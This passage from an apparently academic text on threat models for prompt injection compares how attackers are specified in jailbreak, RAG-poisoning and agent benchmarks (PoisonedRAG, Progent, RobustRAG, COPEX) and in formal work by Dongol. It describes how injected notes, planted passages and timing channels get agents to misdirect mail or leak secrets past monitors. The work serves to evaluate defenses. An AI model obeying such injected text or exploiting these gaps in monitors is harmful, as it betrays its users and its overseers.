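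| Out of scope | Hostile users; false statements in a summary | The same |

The false address for Anna gets past the lock because the notes are listed under both control and trust. That note is an attack because, according to the authority entry, a sender may announce a new address of their own but may not change Anna's.

The test's 0% applies only to the conditions in the right-hand column, which are narrower than those in the middle column in each of the first seven rows. The team could extend the test or narrow its claim to "The lock stopped 200 fixed forwarding instructions within one session," which is accurate and still useful to somebody choosing a defense.

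### Three published threat models

The next table fills in the form for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, PoisonedRAG, and Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent. "Blank" marks a value missing from the threat model.

| Field | MLCommons (jailbreak) | PoisonedRAG (retrieval) | Progent test (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and writers | User's turn; the user | Collection; the attacker | At least one untrusted channel; writer blank |
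| Control | Write all; length blank; a single turn | Insert whole texts; five per question; rank depends on the retriever | Operation, budget and positions blank; the test uses AgentDojo's slots |
| Persistence | None, since there is no history | Planted before the question, read when somebody asks it | Stored memory counts as untrusted; times blank |
| Knowledge | No access to weights or system prompt | Exact question; retriever's parameters in one version | System design and defense; user's task blank |
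| Feedback | The response | None from the language model | Blank, though the attacker may iterate |
| Attempts | One prompt; the benchmark tries one or more rewrites per request | One set of five texts per question | Number blank; the test averages three runs of one template |
| Goal | An unsafe response | A chosen wrong answer; authority blank | A harmful action or a data leak; authority blank |
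| Trust | Implied: everything outside the prompt | Implied: the other documents and the user's question | System prompt, user's direct input, enforcement layer |
| Out of scope | Tools, images, conversations, training | Reading the collection, querying the model | Harm through text alone, control of the weights |

A jailbreak threat model can leave authority blank because the developer's rules settle that question. The blanks in the agent column matter more, because "at least one untrusted channel" could mean a single calendar entry or everything the agent's tools return.

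The Progent column also shows why a form needs both granted and tested values. The threat model lets the attacker iterate and optimize strings against the defense, but the experiment used only one handwritten template, run on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. A reader who saw only the threat model would expect a much harder test. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call the result a single data point.

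### When one attacker is at least as strong as another

Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if A may do everything that B may do, for the same goal. Let S_A be the set of all complete attacks that A's threat model permits, including plans that depend on feedback. Then the condition is

S_B ⊆ S_A

On the form, A must be able to write to every region that B can, with at least the same budget and positions, and must have at least as much knowledge, feedback and number of attempts. If B has more in any field, the order does not hold unless A can make up for it in another way.

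An attacker who can overwrite a document must know its existing text and have the budget to reproduce it to be stronger than one who can append to it. For example, the owner of a hotel's page can write everything on it, but an owner who must overwrite the page without seeing it can't imitate a guest who adds a review to the end.

Even when two attackers can be ordered, their results are comparable only if both experiments use the same system, test cases and scoring rule. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could explain the difference in rates.

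Narisetty and colleagues' experiment contains an ordered pair. One attacker uses AgentDojo's standard template. The other knows Progent and may write whatever it likes in the same slots, which includes the standard template. The second attacker is therefore at least as strong as the first. The measured rates go the other way:

| Application | Standard attack, no defense | Standard attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent |
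|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The stronger attacker can't be weaker than the standard one, because it could have used the standard template, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. If it picks the better template for each application, its success rate is 3.7% on banking and 10.8% on Slack, with a mean of 4.8% across all applications. Choosing the higher of two noisy figures slightly exaggerates these rates. The 2.6% is therefore the result for only one template, and the adaptive attacker's true best rate is higher by an unknown amount.

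Narisetty and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the drop. Progent uses a language model to update its rules, and their template presented the harmful action to that model as a routine, approved step. The softer wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The zeros for Workspace are not evidence about Progent's effectiveness, since the undefended agent read the payload and ignored it.

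### A measured rate is a lower bound

Let p(s) be the success rate of attack s against a given system. The worst case for attacker A is the best attack available:

V(A) = max p(s), over all s in S_A

If A is at least as strong as B, then V(B) ≤ V(A). An experiment doesn't measure V(A). It finds some attack ŝ and measures p(ŝ), and all that follows is

p(ŝ) ≤ V(A)

A measured success rate is a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error, because the search may have missed a better attack. Suppose a strong attacker's search finds nothing that works more than 5% of the time. A weaker attacker may still have a simple attack that the search missed and that works 40% of the time. The strong attacker could use that attack too, so its worst case is at least 40%.

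If a weaker attacker has a high success rate, a stronger one can do at least as well. For example, if a stranger who can send one email succeeds 40% of the time, an attacker who can do everything the stranger can is able to succeed at least 40% of the time. A proven upper bound on the stronger attacker's success rate also applies to the weaker attacker. An erase-and-check certificate for a block of up to 12 tokens anywhere in the request therefore covers a suffix of up to 12 tokens, since the suffix is one of those blocks. A low measured rate for the stronger attacker applies to the weaker one only if the search came close to the best attack.

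Nobody can verify directly that a search found the worst case, but some evidence helps. The same search should do well against the undefended system, or its failure against the defense means little. The success rate should have stopped rising before the search ran out of attempts. The pool of candidates should include every known attack that a weaker attacker could use, which would have prevented the inversion in the Progent test. A second, different search also helps. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, people found attacks that the automated search had missed, which showed that it fell short of the worst case.

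### A pair that cannot be ordered

PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker and RobustRAG's attacker both want a RAG system to give a wrong answer, but neither can do everything the other can.

| Field | PoisonedRAG | RobustRAG, main setting | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Five planted texts, up to five of which may be retrieved | One retrieved passage | PoisonedRAG |
| Positions | Rank depends on the retriever | Any rank | RobustRAG |
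| Knowledge | The question | The question, collection, model and defense | RobustRAG |

Two simple systems show why these attackers can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. The first retrieves ten passages and takes a majority vote. If only three honest passages answer the question, the five passages planted by PoisonedRAG's attacker can win the vote, but the one planted by RobustRAG's attacker can't. The second system answers from the top-ranked passage alone. RobustRAG's attacker can always take that place, while PoisonedRAG's attacker has to outrank every honest passage without knowing what they are. The first system is therefore safer against RobustRAG's attacker, and the second may be safer against PoisonedRAG's.

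A low success rate against one of these attackers is therefore no evidence about the other, even on the same system. A defender who expects both can define a third attacker who gets the larger of the two grants in every field, which here means five retrieved passages at any rank with full knowledge. Any success by either original attacker counts against the system under this combined threat model, and a proof that covers the combined attacker covers both. The drawback is that the defense must also withstand attacks that require the combined capabilities, even if no real attacker has them.

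### NIST and OWASP

Several published schemes classify attackers or attacks. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists four attacker capabilities: controlling training data, controlling the model, submitting inputs (query access), and changing documents or web pages that the model will read when it runs (resource control). NIST classifies the attacker's knowledge separately, from white-box to black-box, and sorts goals into disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse.

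This division separates the hostile user from the hostile sender, which the term "prompt injection" alone does not do. NIST also notes that only some users with query access can adjust how the model samples its words or see the probabilities it assigns. But NIST doesn't distinguish levels of resource control, so it treats the owner of a website and a visitor who leaves one comment as having the same capability.

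OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its current list of leading risks for language model applications in August and mapped it to other frameworks, including NIST's. According to a summary by the software vendor Respan (2026), the entry on prompt injection lists retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, intermediate reasoning and stored memory as possible routes for an attack. A separate entry covers weaknesses in similarity search, many of which can be exploited without a planted instruction. Another, Hidden Context Exposure, extends the older entry on leaked system prompts to include tool schemas and retrieved policy text.

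*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has entries for memory and context poisoning, for tools and other components from outside suppliers, and for forged messages between agents. Together the two lists are a good check on field 1 because they mention regions a developer might forget.

The OWASP lists are less useful for the other fields of a threat model because their entries are risks, and one attack can fall under several. For example, a poisoned memory that redirects an agent is both memory poisoning and goal hijacking. The rankings also don't measure how often attacks succeed. Respan reports that practitioners' votes determined three quarters of the 2026 order and recorded incidents one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so fewer successful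 attacks reach public databases. A threat model that cites an entry should also give the edition, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

### COPEX and the edge of the context

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark for agents that get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, write the context as an equation. At turn t, the model reads

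c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)

where h is the fixed system instruction, p is the user's task, S_t is the set of tool schemas (the machine-readable descriptions of the tools), and R_≤t is every tool response so far. The attacker can't change h or the model's weights. They control one of four entry surfaces: the user's task and the content that feeds into it, the client program, the server with its tools, or the network connection.

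The equation also shows what the model can't observe. Someone who redirects the network connection may take over a tool without adding anything to the context, and training the model would not help it resist. Birhan and colleagues therefore report results by attack surface. Over 3,375 trials with nine models, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time through the user's task, 67.7% through the client, 62.5% through the server and 71.4% through the connection.

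The last figure should be read with COPEX's distinction in mind. Only three of the 25 attack types use the connection, and one of them redirects the client where the model cannot see it and succeeds with every model. If that attack succeeded in every trial, the other two averaged 57.1%, and without it the connection's rate falls from the highest of the four to the lowest. A reader should exclude that attack when comparing models but include it when judging whether the system is safe.

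COPEX also shows how persistence can undo a defense. Its scanner examines each tool schema only when the tool registers, so it would miss a later change. The scoring method can also change the measured success rate, as it did on six attacks that Birhan and colleagues scored both with fixed checks on the record of the run and with a language model as judge. The detection rule therefore belongs in field 7.

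### A formal account of excess leaks

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the most exact threat model of the four. It covers agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text, and one kind of attacker goal, learning the user's secrets. Noninterference, the usual formal requirement, means that nothing the attacker sees may depend on those secrets. That is too strict for a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free.

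Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor on its tool calls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Two runs leak a pair of secrets if the attacker sends the same input in both and sees something different:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are runs with different secrets, Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the real agent leaks. Suppose an injected instruction makes the assistant send out the user's calendar. This is not an extra leak, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the instruction also obtains a password reset code, that is an extra leak, because no meeting request would produce the code. For leaks, relative security is a formal counterpart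 of the question about authority in field 7.

Dongol's threat model has three axes. Observation is what the attacker sees, from the content and order of messages up to their timing and any refusals. Control of the model covers which text the model takes as an instruction and when it obeys. Injection is what an obeyed instruction can do, such as make one tool call or run a whole program.

This example shows why a threat model has to state each axis. A user, Alice, approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor lets one message with that text go out. An injected instruction tells the agent to send a private value s. If s differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the injected call and the planned reply goes out afterward. If s equals the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same message in both cases, but it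 arrives one step earlier in the second. The agent is therefore secure against an attacker who sees only messages, but an attacker who can also time them learns whether s equals the approved reply.

The main theorem is about a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, and does so before any untrusted text reaches the model, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees messages but not their timing. The proof covers every text and every point at which the model might obey, provided that each injection makes a single call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The budget and position fields can therefore be set to "any". The attacker's write access is still narrow, because they can't change the plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs.

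The definition has limits, some of which Dongol points out. A monitor that blocks everything passes, so utility needs its own test. A task that must send a reply after reading an email can't use the fence. The definition also compares pairs of secrets and doesn't measure how much information leaks. If a service tells anyone whether a guessed code is right, then for any two codes, some guess distinguishes them. An injection that reveals the whole code therefore counts as relatively secure, even though a guesser learns only one yes or no per try. Dongol gives a stricter version for such cases. Attacks that cause harmful actions without a leak are out of scope, as are poisoned tool descriptions.

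The four schemes can be compared by how they treat two cases from earlier, the hotel page and the note about Anna's address:

| Scheme | Hotel guest and hotel owner | False note, written Monday and read Friday |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Both have resource control | Resource control |
| OWASP | Both are prompt injection | Memory and context poisoning |
| COPEX | Both write part of a tool response | No separate term for memory |
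| Dongol | Both write an untrusted input | Breaks the assumption that a new session starts clean |

None of the schemes separates the guest from the owner. That distinction matters in experiments, as the effect of payload position on SecAlign showed, but not for Dongol's theorem, which holds for both.

### Whether to assume the strongest attacker

A skeptic might say that specifying the attacker's access in this much detail is unnecessary. If every paper assumed an attacker who knows everything and can write everything outside the defense itself, readers would not have to compare what each attacker was granted, and a defense that survived would be safe against everyone. The history of the field supports this view, since adaptive attackers have broken many defenses whose designers had tested them against weaker attackers.

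Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, object to part of this. They accept that an attacker who can change an agent's entire environment is useful for validating defenses, but argue that this assumption "overstates the attacker's capabilities" and poorly reflects real performance. They limit their own attacker to "realistic attack surfaces". A threat model that uses this phrase needs to list the surfaces, because a pop-up is realistic for an attacker who owns the site but not for one who writes a review.

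Overstating the attacker's access also rules out defenses that work. Voting is useless if the attacker may plant every retrieved passage. The send lock is useless if they may write the user's turn, since they can then name the recipient. But a stranger who sends an email can't write the user's turn, and against that attacker the lock is effective within a session and adds little overhead. Developers who plan for an all-powerful attacker can use only defenses that block most of what an agent does. Even ordinary protection has large drawbacks. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent lowered the share of user tasks completed under standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

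A threat model works better when it separates what an attacker knows from what the attacker can write. Defenders have little control over an attacker's knowledge. Code leaks, papers describe the defense, and anyone who can subscribe to a product can practice attacks on it, with better odds after every retry. Write access is enforced by a mechanism the defender can inspect, such as a permission, a filter or the program that assembles the context. A threat model can therefore assume that the attacker knows everything except a few named secrets and searches hard for a successful attack, but can write only in the regions outsiders can reach. Cryptographers have long reasoned this way, assuming that an opponent knows the whole system apart from the key.

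Both sides of the dispute already do this to some extent. Narisetty and colleagues' attacker knows the defense but can write only to untrusted channels. Dongol's attacker decides how the model misbehaves but can't edit the plan. Wang and colleagues restrict what the attacker can write, then test with a program trained to find new attacks. The program's attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against their model and more than 60% against Meta SecAlign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's advice for 2026 is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. This assumption is pessimistic about the model, but it doesn't add to the regions of the context that the attacker controls.

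A threat model that gives the attacker strong knowledge can still overstate how often attacks will succeed in practice. PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the exact wording of a question, and rephrasing the question lowers the success rate of several such attacks. Authors should therefore assume realistic knowledge when they estimate real risk, but a claim that a defense holds should not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

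The author should also give evidence for the limits on where an attacker can write. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that a developer might list as the user's own data, although anyone can add to it by sending an invitation. For each region in field 8, the author should name the mechanism that stops outsiders from writing to it. If no such mechanism exists, or nobody has checked it, the region belongs in field 2.
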